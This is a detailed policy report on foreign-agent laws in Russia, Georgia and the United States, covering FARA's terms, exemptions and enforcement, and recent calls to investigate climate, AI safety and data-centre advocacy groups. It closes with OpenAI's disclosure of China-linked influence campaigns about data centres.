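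The Russian branch of WWF, the conservation organisation, tried to stay neutral after the invasion of Ukraine. A representative told Althier and colleagues that it immediately decided to make no statements about the war. WWF and Greenpeace had advised the environment ministry and helped to draft legislation, which should have given officials a reason to let them keep operating. In 2023 the authorities nevertheless designated WWF Russia a foreign agent and declared WWF International and Greenpeace International undesirable. WWF Russia cut its international ties, gave up the panda logo and reduced its staff. Greenpeace's Russian branch closed.

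Staying silent on politics did work for many other groups, according to the same interviews. One designated group kept its seats on public councils because officials valued its work on nature reserves, and another used its regional contacts to get off the register. Such successes are easier to find than failures because the people who can describe them still run organisations. But WWF's experience shows that neither working on a technical subject nor staying silent reliably protects a group.

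### Moving abroad

Nadezhda Kutepova's group, Planet of Hopes, defended radiation victims in Ozersk, a closed nuclear town in Russia. After the government designated the group a foreign agent, state television accused it of industrial espionage and showed the building where she lived, and she received a death threat the next day. She left Russia in 2015. From France, she kept campaigning against the town's nuclear plant and collected residents' complaints online. But she could no longer run the public office where people from closed towns had brought their problems, and she told Human Rights Watch that their voices could "hardly be heard".

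The rights group OVD-Info (2021) reported a new wave of journalists and human rights defenders leaving Russia because of the risks of foreign-agent status. The war then forced many more into exile. Relocation is easiest for people with foreign contacts, portable skills and a job that does not depend on meeting clients. Ecodefence, the first applicant in the Strasbourg case, now has members across the EU. In 2022 and 2023 it worked with German environmental groups to identify companies that were breaking sanctions on Russia, according to Althier and colleagues. This work was useful but different from the group's earlier local campaigns against Russian projects.

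Russian human rights groups have often divided their work between countries. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a "hybrid mode" in which organisations raise money abroad and help people inside Russia through decentralised networks, and it considers talk of a Russian "civil desert" overstated. Dividing the work this way leaves colleagues in Russia exposed to prosecution and makes the groups more dependent on foreign donors, whose funding shrank sharply in 2025.

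Georgian groups that leave gain less from the move, because the grant-permit rule can still apply to them abroad. Opening an office in Berlin can protect a group's bank account from a Georgian freezing order, but the group may still need the Georgian government's consent for its next grant, and any staff who remain in Tbilisi can be prosecuted if it accepts the grant without that consent.

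## The United States record: how FARA has been read and enforced

FARA requires the agents of foreign principals to register with the Justice Department, report on their work and label what they distribute. It does not ban, cap or tax foreign funding of American groups. Congress passed it in 1938, hoping that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propaganda, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. Congress has amended it ten times, most heavily in 1966. Its control test is narrower than the funding tests in Russia's 2012 law and Hungary's 2017 law, but its other terms are very broad. How far it reaches advocacy groups depends largely on how officials and judges interpret a few of its terms.

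### Foreign principals and their agents

The full text of FARA is in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*. A foreign principal can be a foreign government or political party, almost any person outside the United States, or any organisation based abroad or founded under foreign law. A private foundation in Zurich is therefore a foreign principal, as is the government of China.

Some people register under FARA for private foreign principals. In October 2026 Cori Bush, a former member of Congress, registered to organise trips to the West Bank for a Belgian nonprofit. Of the $25,000 budget, $7,000 was for registration and compliance reports, according to JNS's *Former ‘Squad’ member Cori Bush registers as foreign agent*. A small group could spend a large part of a modest grant on registration and reporting.

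An agent is anyone who acts as a foreign principal's representative or employee, or who acts in another role "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of that principal. Orders or requests from an intermediary also count if any of its activities are supervised, directed or controlled by a foreign principal, even indirectly, or are "financed, or subsidized in whole or in major part" by one.

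The words "financed, or subsidized" describe the intermediary who gives the instructions, though people often misread them as a funding test for the agent who follows them. Suppose a Danish foundation pays 80% of a Chicago group's budget, and the group hires a publicist to campaign for a new law. The grant alone does not make the group the foundation's agent. But the publicist takes instructions from a group that is mostly financed from abroad, and may have to register if the campaign is in the foundation's interests. Read literally, the clause could even cover the group's own staff.

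Before 1966, FARA was closer to a funding test, because its definition of a foreign principal included American organisations that foreign principals subsidised. Congress removed those organisations from the definition in 1966, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The Justice Department's regulations, in the copy on Casemine, still count anyone whom a foreign principal finances "in major part" as a foreign principal. The department has not explained how broadly it applies this rule. In its main guidance on agency, it mentions the intermediary clause in a footnote and declines to interpret it.

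### What an agent has to do to be covered

To fall under FARA, an agent must also do one of several things in the United States for the foreign principal or in its interests. The broadest is political activity, which means anything the agent believes will, or intends to, "in any way influence" officials or any section of the public on American policy. A newspaper article that urges a change in the law is enough.

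An agent can also come under the act by doing public relations or political consulting for the principal, representing it before federal officials, or collecting or handing out money for it. A charity that passes a foreign foundation's money to other groups as the foundation's agent could therefore have to register even if it publishes nothing.

Georgia copied most of the resulting duties in 2025, including the sworn statement, the six-monthly updates and the notice on materials. The notice gives the principal's name and where to find more information, so it is more useful to readers than Russia's label. It does not have to include the words "foreign agent", but journalists and opponents will use them because they are in the act's title.

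A wilful violation of FARA carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. An organisation's directors and officers are personally responsible for its registration, even after it dissolves. Non-citizens convicted under the act can be deported, a serious risk for groups that employ foreign researchers.

### The exemptions and their limits

An agent who meets all these conditions may still be exempt. Four exemptions matter most to nonprofits:

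- The academic exemption covers people who engage "only" in genuine religious, scholarly, scientific or artistic work. Under the department's regulations, they lose it if they also engage in political activity for the foreign principal. A researcher who publishes a study is safer than one who takes it to Congress at the funder's request.
- The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical trade. A related clause covers other activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest", and this is the one that a nonprofit is more likely to need.
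- The lobbying exemption covers agents who have registered under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which asks for less information. It is open only to agents of private principals who actually lobby, and the department refuses it if a foreign government is the main beneficiary.
- The humanitarian exemption covers fundraising, but only for medical aid, food and clothing.

The humanitarian exemption is narrow enough to cause trouble for ordinary charities. In October 2026 the Brandeis Center, a Jewish civil rights group, asked the Justice Department to investigate UNRWA USA, which raises money for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. It argued, among other things, that the money also paid for education, summer camps and building projects (Walker, 2026, *Brandeis Center urges Justice Department to investigate UNRWA USA*).

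Anyone who claims a FARA exemption has to prove that it applies, so a nonprofit that relies on one needs to keep evidence of who chose its projects and whose interests they served.

### How courts and officials read "request"

FARA can cover people who act at the "request" of a foreign principal. In 1982 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the everyday meaning of that word, which would make a foreign agent of any American who wrote to a senator at a foreign friend's suggestion. The case concerned the Irish Northern Aid Committee, which raised money in the United States for the republican cause in Northern Ireland. The judges placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea". Asking a few identifiable people to do something specific may make them agents, but a general appeal to a large ethnic or religious community does not.

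The Department of Justice's *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, published in May 2020, builds on that ruling. It distinguishes a person acting independently from one acting as the "alter ego" of the foreign principal. A request can make someone an agent only if it involves some power over them or some sense of obligation. Officials consider how specific the request was, whether the principal paid for the work or applied pressure, whether the person had independent reasons to do it, and how closely the two stayed in touch. Being persuaded by a foreigner does not by itself make someone an agent, which is the clearest difference from Russia's influence test.

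The guidance uses Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, as an example of how money matters. He lobbied American officials on matters of interest to Libya. He may have sincerely wanted better relations, but officials no longer considered his lobbying independent once he had accepted $220,000 from the Libyan government.

These factors conflict for a typical grant. The money and regular contact suggest agency, while a group's long record of holding the same views suggests independence. An open call for proposals is less like a "request" than is an email asking one group to oppose one bill. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes "request" as very broad and says the 1982 decision offers little practical help. Covington sells advice on this uncertainty, but the department's guidance also quotes the court's admission that the word's limits are hard to locate.

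### What the department has told nonprofits

Groups that are unsure whether FARA covers their plans can ask the department for an advisory opinion. The 2019 opinion in this table is from the 2020 guidance, and the others are from Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025*.

| Date | Facts | Register? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | US organisation with 30–50% of its funding from a foreign government, campaigning for Americans with roots in that country | Yes |
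| 7 October 2024 | Two US law professors doing a study for a US NGO, with some administrative help from its foreign subsidiary | No |
| 11 October 2024 | US individual lobbying for a foreign NGO for sanctions on foreign fossil fuels and for renewable energy aid | Yes |
| 16 October 2024 | US nonprofit running a conference abroad with a foreign organisation and paying for US policymakers and journalists to attend | Yes |
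| June 2025 | US organisation building on a foreign body's work, but focused on harms in the United States | No, if neither directed by a foreign government or party nor promoting its interests |

The fossil fuel lobbyist argued that the whole world would benefit from the work. Officials rejected this argument and found that the work mainly served foreign interests, including those of one particular government. A group with a global mission therefore cannot assume that the mission will exempt it. The June 2025 organisation did better by tying its work to a domestic problem.

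In another opinion, summarised in ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits*, officials relied partly on the fact that a foreign donor had not significantly influenced the American nonprofit's activities. Under such opinions, a foreign grant does not automatically trigger registration. But other groups find the opinions hard to use, because the department removes names and many details before publishing them. The department announced no opinions in 2025, though a law firm found 17 on its website that September through keyword searches. Those 17 later became inaccessible.

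### The prosecution of W.E.B. Du Bois

In February 1951 a federal grand jury indicted W.E.B. Du Bois, the 82-year-old historian and civil rights leader, and four colleagues for failing to register the Peace Information Center as a foreign agent. Du Bois had chaired the New York center, which circulated the Stockholm Appeal, an international petition to ban nuclear weapons. The Justice Department had told the center to register as an agent of the Paris peace committee behind the petition. The center's officers denied acting for anyone abroad, and they had closed it in October 1950, four months before the indictment.

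A judge rejected their argument that FARA was unconstitutional, and the case went to trial in November 1951. Prosecutors could show that the center and the Paris committee had the same aims, but not that one had acted for the other. The trial judge acquitted the defendants before the defence presented its case.

The requirement to prove agency protected Du Bois from conviction, even under the broader text in force before 1966, but the center had already closed more than a year before the acquittal. Du Bois also had to spend months raising money for his defence, and the State Department later denied him a passport for several years.

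### Environmental groups, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee wrote to four environmental organisations (the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Center for Biological Diversity, the World Resources Institute and Earthjustice) about possible foreign influence. They asked the Natural Resources Defense Council about its work in China and whether it should register under FARA. Two of the others had worked with Japanese activists to oppose an American military base in Okinawa. Congressional committees can demand documents but cannot bring charges. The Republicans lost their House majority that November, and no prosecution followed.

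State officials took up the idea on a much larger scale. In December 2025, 26 state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate Energy Foundation China and the Center for Climate Integrity, in a letter from the Montana Department of Justice (2025). On 12 February 2026, 19 of them asked it to investigate more than 150 American climate groups. That letter, from the Montana Department of Justice (2026), concerns nearly $2 billion that the groups had received from five European foundations over about a decade:

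| Foundation | Based in | Given to US groups |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | Switzerland | $750 million |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation | United Kingdom | $553 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | United Kingdom | Almost $530 million |
| KR Foundation | Denmark | Over $36 million |
| Laudes Foundation | Switzerland | Nearly $20 million |

The figures come from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog. The attorneys general based their argument that the groups were foreign agents on how the foundations manage grants, not on the money alone. Oak visits applicants and signs a letter with each grantee. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation pays only if grantees keep to a work plan, a budget and milestones. KR holds back the last 10% of a grant until it approves the final report, and may send its own consultants to inspect the work.

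A 2021 advisory opinion gives this argument some support. According to the letter, officials found that a nonprofit was an agent when its contract required it to carry out detailed tasks for a foreign principal's benefit and to report on its progress to keep receiving money. But the attorneys general inferred the terms of individual grants from the foundations' general policies. They did not establish who proposed each project, or whether the group would have done the same work with an American grant.

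Most large foundations, foreign or domestic, ask for budgets and progress reports to check that grantees spent the money as promised. If these requirements were enough to make a grantee a foreign agent, FARA would cover nearly all project grants from abroad, and its control test would cover nearly everything that a funding test does. The argument for agency is stronger where a foundation earmarked money for a particular American policy fight. KR, for example, gave over $300,000 to one project for financial regulation and for "Pushing Back on the Anti-ESG Movement in the USA". The anti-ESG movement opposes the use of environmental and social criteria in investment.

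The attorneys general also relied on the clause about handing out money. The largest recipient, ClimateWorks Foundation, had received about $344 million from the foundations and funds other environmental groups. Since a group like this clearly distributes money, the dispute would be almost entirely about whether it acts as the foundations' agent.

The Justice Department declined to comment when the letter became public, according to Fox News' *Republican attorneys general demand DOJ investigate foreign funding*. No charges or registrations appear to have resulted by late November 2026. The Montana Attorney General's *Attorney General Knudsen urges USDOJ to investigate 150 climate groups* lists the 19 signatories by state. All of them hold office in states that produce fossil fuels or have Republican leaders, and in the letter they complain of an "extreme, foreign, activist agenda". The attorneys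 general may be right about some of the grants, but their choice of targets followed the groups' politics.

### The 2025 memo and the cases that continued

On her first day in office in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for "alleged conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She gave the same instruction for Section 951, a separate criminal law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. She directed the department to concentrate instead on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing the risk of "weaponization".

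Under that memo, a policy group with a grant from a private foundation should face little risk of prosecution. Prosecutors cited the memo in July 2025 when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, but they continued most of their pending cases. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera and an associate of FARA offences for secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government. A WilmerHale article on Mondaq treats this and other cases, and the Justice Department's public reminder of the penalties in September 2026, as possible signs of renewed enforcement.

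The case closest to ordinary policy work was that of Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst who became a think-tank expert on Korea. Prosecutors accused her of writing articles and sharing notes of official meetings at the direction of South Korean intelligence officers. They said the officers gave her luxury goods and paid her employer about $37,000. When she objected that South Korea was an ally, the Justice Department answered that FARA applies to any undisclosed foreign principal.

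Two weeks before Sue Mi Terry's trial was due, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for 12 months and then drop it if she met certain conditions. She agreed to a statement of facts but did not have to admit guilt, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Defers Prosecution In Sue Mi Terry Case* (2026). The deal leaves no ruling on when contact with foreign officials makes a scholar a foreign agent.

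Activists have fared worse under Section 951. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld the convictions of four people linked to two Black activist groups, the African People's Socialist Party and the Black Hammer Party, for conspiring to act as Russian agents. The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026) calls this a FARA case, but the charges were under Section 951. The newspaper, which supports the defendants, notes that the jury acquitted them of actually being unregistered agents. The defendants received probation and community service. The case involved a foreign government, so it has little bearing on groups with private foreign donors.

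### NSPM-7

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025. It directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the funding of political violence. Their targets include NGOs, and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations, that break FARA or launder money by supporting groups that "support or encourage domestic terrorism" (White House, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, 2025).

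Mondaq's *Turning Powerful Post-9/11 Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets* argues that NSPM-7 conflicts with Bondi's memo, since a foreign foundation that funds an NGO is hardly engaged in traditional espionage. The two are compatible in principle, because investigators may open an inquiry that never leads prosecutors to bring a FARA charge. But even without a charge, an FBI inquiry could damage a nonprofit.

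The clause requires a link to domestic terrorism, so it should not apply to a group that only publishes policy papers. But "encourage" is vague, and officials decide what it covers when they open an investigation. GCN's *The Organized Political Violence Memo*, written for American nonprofits, notes that NSPM-7 creates no new legal authority but directs aggressive use of existing powers.

Investigators can also use laws other than FARA. In June 2026 a federal grand jury began examining the funding of left-wing groups by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. According to JNS's *Justice Dept launches grand jury probe into Shanghai-based businessman*, the possible offences include wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. None of these requires prosecutors to prove that anyone acted at a foreign principal's request.

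### New rules, state laws and bills

The Biden administration proposed changes to the FARA regulations in January 2025. The Trump administration did not say what it would do with them until 14 August 2026, when it said in its regulatory agenda that the Justice Department was considering a final rule with many of the proposals. According to the agenda, the rule would widen exemptions that companies and law firms commonly use and clarify how digital media must be labelled.

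Nonprofits may gain less from the rule. Mayer Brown warns that organisations without a profit motive already struggle to use the exemptions in the commercial clause unless they can show that their work serves American interests. *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still described the changes as likely on 23 November 2026, so the department had probably not issued the rule by then.

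Several states have passed their own foreign-agent laws, which lawyers call "baby FARAs". Mayer Brown lists Texas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and Oklahoma. Most cover work for "countries of concern", such as China, Russia and Iran, or for entities under those countries' jurisdiction, so they usually wouldn't cover a grant from a British or Swiss foundation. But the definitions and duties differ, so a group that campaigns in all five states has to check each state's law as well as the federal one.

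Bills in Congress have sought to go beyond FARA by regulating foreign money directly. In May 2024 the House Ways and Means Committee approved one that would have made tax-exempt groups report foreign contributions, and another that would have penalised them for giving to political committees after taking foreign money. Neither became law before that Congress ended. Both bills depended on whether a group took foreign money, so the arguments about "request" and control would have been irrelevant.

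The campaign for such laws continues. *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left's Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Americans for Public Trust wrote to all 50 governors and to officials on six congressional committees about its new database, which records more than $5 billion in foreign money going to American nonprofits. The total does not show how much of the money paid for political work.

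### Free speech and the cost of a vague law

The First Amendment protects Americans who agree with a foreign government or repeat its arguments, as the department's guidance acknowledges. The federal appeals court in Washington noted in 1986 that Congress did not want registration "to stifle internal debate" among citizens who sympathise with foreign views but take no direction from abroad. A prosecution based only on shared opinions should therefore fail, as the case against Du Bois did.

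Courts have been less willing to strike down FARA's duties. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, which the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under FARA. He argued that the term would damage his reputation. The Supreme Court upheld the term because the statute defined it neutrally and left him free to show the films. The Russian Constitutional Court later defended "foreign agent" in much the same way, and its argument has the same weakness. In 1995, Congress replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" in most of the labelling rules, though the word "propaganda" remains in one clause on communications with officials.

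*Meese v. Keene* makes it hard to challenge FARA's labels themselves, but not its vague terms. The Justice Department itself cites the Supreme Court's warning that unclear criminal laws can deter people from lawful speech. A nonprofit's directors risk prison if they misjudge a word whose limits courts have admitted they cannot define precisely. They may therefore refuse a grant or drop a joint project with a foreign partner, and records of FARA cases would not show these decisions.

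The usual reply is that the risk is remote. The Justice Department's inspector general counted only seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015. Cases have become more common since, but recent defendants have mostly been politicians, officials and lobbyists accused of hiding paid work for foreign governments. A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness, which protects groups that made an honest mistake. Civil suits are limited too, because the appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that the department cannot sue to make people register once they have stopped working for the foreign principal.

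This record is good evidence that a group with an ordinary foundation grant is unlikely to face trial. It is weaker evidence about the chilling effect, which depends on what directors, insurers and donors fear. Nobody seems to have measured how many American groups have turned down foreign grants because of FARA, and much of the published advice comes from law firms that profit from caution. Opponents can also threaten a group with very little effort. A member of Congress or a state attorney general can publicly ask for an investigation, and the group then has to pay lawyers and reassure donors even if the Justice Department never replies.

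## Documented cases: calls to use FARA against AI safety and data-centre advocates

American politicians have repeatedly asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. In 2024 the target was a British research group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the 2026 requests concern opponents of the data centres that train and run AI systems, but some also include people who warn that AI could threaten humanity.

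### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In November 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, co-hosted an invitation-only conference on AI safety in San Francisco. Its partner was the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. On 21 November Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that GovAI should have registered under FARA. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) put on its website, Cruz gave several examples of GovAI's political activity besides the conference:

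- It had answered the administration's requests for public comments on AI policy.
- It had spoken at the AI Insight Forum, a series of Senate meetings on AI.
- Its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington in person.
- It seemed to have helped shape draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cites its work several times.
- It belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which was developing safety guidelines.

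Cruz called GovAI's American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. He added that most of GovAI's officers and directors were foreign citizens and that its director, Ben Garfinkel, lived in the UK.

Much of the letter is about policy. Cruz wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", and warned that European-style AI rules would hold back American companies and lead to censorship. Neither point is relevant to whether GovAI is anyone's agent. Like the state attorneys general who later accused climate groups, Cruz targeted a group whose views he opposed.

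A GovAI spokesperson told FedScoop that GovAI was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately comment, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz had given the department until 12 December to hand over its correspondence with GovAI and any registration records for the group.

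It is unclear what the Justice Department did next. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that FARA investigations are confidential and that officials cannot give updates on tips, so a lack of news does not mean that they rejected the complaint.

### Whether FARA covers GovAI

Under FARA, GovAI is a foreign principal because it is based in the UK, and its efforts to influence American AI policy count as political activity, even where officials asked for its views.

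The difficulty is identifying the agent. Cruz wrote that GovAI qualifies as a "principal of a foreign agent", then concluded that GovAI should register. But FARA makes agents register, not their principals. The facts in his letter could support three different claims about who the agent is:

- GovAI might be acting for the British government. Cruz's evidence is the joint conference and GovAI's research collaborations with the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither shows that the institute requested or directed GovAI's work on American policy.
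- The American branch might be acting for its British parent. The law firm Wiley understood Cruz this way in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). British control of the branch supports this claim, but if the branch is an empty shell, it may not have done anything as an agent.
- GovAI's British staff might be acting for their employer. FARA covers a foreign principal's employees, so staff who lobbied in person in Washington fit its wording best. Cruz mentions this lobbying but does not make the argument.

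Even then, the staff might be exempt. Cruz claimed that no exemption applied, but he discussed only the one for academic and scientific work. He was probably right about that one, because GovAI lobbies and the Justice Department advised in a June 2023 opinion, which he cited, that any political activity rules it out. He did not consider the exemptions for registered lobbyists or for work that does not mainly serve a foreign interest.

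Cruz also quoted FARA in a way that changed its meaning for any group with foreign donors. The act covers people who act on orders or requests from a foreign principal, or from "a person any of whose activities" a foreign principal directs or largely finances. The financing clause therefore describes the person giving the orders or requests. Cruz left out "a person any of" and joined the remaining fragments with his own "or". In his version, an organisation "whose activities are" largely financed from abroad is itself an agent if it engages in political activity for its funder or in its funder's interests.

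Cruz's version would replace the control test with a funding test, so a research group in Boston that got 60% of its budget from a London foundation would be an agent whenever its political work served the foundation's interests, even if it chose its own topics. Cruz gave no figures for GovAI's funding, so his case against GovAI does not depend on the altered wording. But someone who copied the passage could base an entire complaint against another group on that wording.

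### The Bitcoin Policy Institute report

Several of the 2026 letters rely on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on 18 May. The institute is an American think tank that campaigns for US leadership in computing infrastructure, so it has a stake in the dispute over data centres. The institute argues that foreigners are working against American AI through state media, a network of left-wing non-profits and the foundations of European billionaires.

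In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices, and the state-run China Daily made a similar argument in March 2026. Russia's state broadcaster RT has promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four states. The institute points out that China subsidises electricity for its own data centres, so its outlets are hardly neutral. But these outlets published under their own names, and Americans do not become China's agents by watching a CGTN video and agreeing with it.

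The non-profits receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. In June, a federal grand jury began examining his funding of left-wing groups. According to a Fox News review that the institute cites, he channelled about $278 million to six US non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The institute's examples include an article by the anti-war group CodePink opposing data centres and a series of publications by the think tank Tricontinental opposing American limits on chip exports. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Singham says he does not work at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party.

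FARA could apply here without proof of Chinese government money. Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, can himself be a foreign principal, so prosecutors would need to show that the groups acted at his order or request, or under his direction or control. The institute's evidence mostly shows that the groups share staff, publish each other's articles and often agree with Beijing. This suggests that they coordinate with one another, but it does not show who decides what they campaign on.

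The report's largest figure is the $2 billion that foreign-linked foundations have given to American advocacy groups. The institute claims that "a significant portion" now goes to organisations leading the campaign against data centres. But it also cites an American Energy Institute finding that 12 groups opposing data centres had received just over $39 million from foreign donors, equal to about 2% of $2 billion. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different donors and years, but it gives little support to the claim.

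The report's clearest chain of funding begins with the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, whose foundation gave about $1.3 million in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days later. The institute takes this speed as a sign of coordination, but advocacy groups routinely sign joint letters, and sympathetic politicians often act on them. The Wyss Foundation is an American tax-exempt organisation, and its founder's nationality does not make it a foreign principal.

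The report also attributes local decisions against data centres to foreign funding. Towns and counties had passed at least 54 moratoriums by May 2026. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. The institute accepts that people have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and grid capacity. These concerns could explain much of the opposition even without foreign funding.

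### The letters of June and July 2026

On 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who chair the president's council of science advisers. According to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026), they cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against AI development and asked for a briefing by 18 June. Portuondo's *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026) reports that they attributed the growing opposition to data centres at least partly to campaigns with links to China.

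Six days later Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche for a full investigation. His letter (Sen. Cotton's office, 2026) is barely a page long, and its two footnotes cite the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham. Cotton complained that nobody in the network had faced charges under FARA.

Cotton overstated one of the institute's claims. The institute had reported that Delhi police, in a charge sheet against an Indian news site, called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Cotton wrote that "various investigations have found" this to be true. The institute had attributed the phrase to only one charge sheet, which contains accusations that prosecutors still have to prove.

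On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden and five other House Republicans also wrote to Blanche. Their letter, from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), cites the May report and a second one from the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The second accuses the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which the institute calls the political arm of Singham's network, of leading a national campaign against the AI supply chain. Gooden and his colleagues asked the department to examine four things:

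- whether groups properly disclose money connected to adversarial governments when they campaign on AI
- whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA
- whether anyone is using non-profits to hide foreign influence on technology policy
- whether government agencies need to coordinate more closely

The request about FARA registration is much broader than the accusations against Singham. It is not limited to opponents of data centres or to groups with Chinese money. It would cover an AI safety group that lobbied for tighter limits on chip exports to China, even though Beijing opposes those limits.

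Cotton and Gooden both rely on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which relies on earlier press reports and on research by Americans for Public Trust, the conservative watchdog behind the figures on climate funding. Gooden's letter also cites that watchdog's testimony to Congress. The letters therefore do not independently confirm foreign influence, and a mistake in one source could be repeated in the others.

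### How AI safety became part of the accusation

| Date | Who asked | Addressed to | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cruz | Justice Department | GovAI |
| 4 June 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Republicans | FBI and presidential science advisers | China-linked campaigns against data centres |
| 10 June 2026 | Cotton | Justice Department | Singham's network and other foreign-funded opponents of data centres |
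| 21 July 2026 | Gooden and five colleagues | Justice Department | Singham's network and foreign-funded campaigns on AI infrastructure |
| 23 September 2026 | Jason Smith and John Moolenaar | Internal Revenue Service | China-linked tax-exempt groups said to oppose data centres |

Of these requests, only Cruz's was mainly about an AI safety group. The others were about campaigns over electricity bills, water, land use or American foreign policy. Someone can oppose a local data centre without believing that AI endangers humanity, and an AI safety group may have no view on where companies build.

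Cotton nevertheless connects the two causes in his letter. Right after describing foreign money behind opposition to data centres, he mentions a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Sanders hosted at the Capitol on 29 April. He objects that two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates". The Bitcoin Policy Institute identifies them as Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University and advises China's State Council, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In its report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute calls the panel the culmination of the foreign influence campaign.

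Listeners had good reason to want to know the two men's official roles. But the remarks the institute quotes from Xue are about relations between the United States and China. He called the idea of an AI race between them inaccurate and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation on safety. Sanders invited the speakers, and Cotton offered no evidence that China had asked him to. Hosting the panel would not make Sanders an agent under FARA unless he did so at China's request or under some form of Chinese direction or control.

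Cotton had some basis for linking the two causes, since they overlap in Sanders's own work. Sanders had introduced his bill for a data-centre moratorium a month before the panel. But evidence about one cause is not evidence about everyone in the other. Payments from Singham to CodePink, for example, don't show who funds research on the risks of advanced AI.

President Trump went further in two social media posts in September. In one, he attacked people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres harm neighbourhoods as revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause". In the other, on 14 September, he wrote that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Neither post acknowledged, as Cotton had, that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources.

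### What OpenAI found

The best direct evidence of a covert Chinese campaign comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June 2026 it announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes what they did.

OpenAI named one campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The users behind it wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for short comments and comic strips, mostly in English, blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X, next to links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the users worked at a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. One of the users' reports discussed how to create believable Facebook accounts and avoid detection.

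The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed Trump but left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI also connected it to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The vocabulary of the campaign's users suggested links to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

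Neither campaign had much success. Most of the posts OpenAI found in the "Tech and Tariffs" operation received little or no engagement, and OpenAI placed the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. It also found no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the campaign's own activity. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reported that the campaigns did not seem effective.

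OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target of the false claims, so it had reason to emphasise the threat, which makes its finding of little effect more credible. However, it could examine only the use of ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that users run on their own computers, so it may have missed other campaigns.

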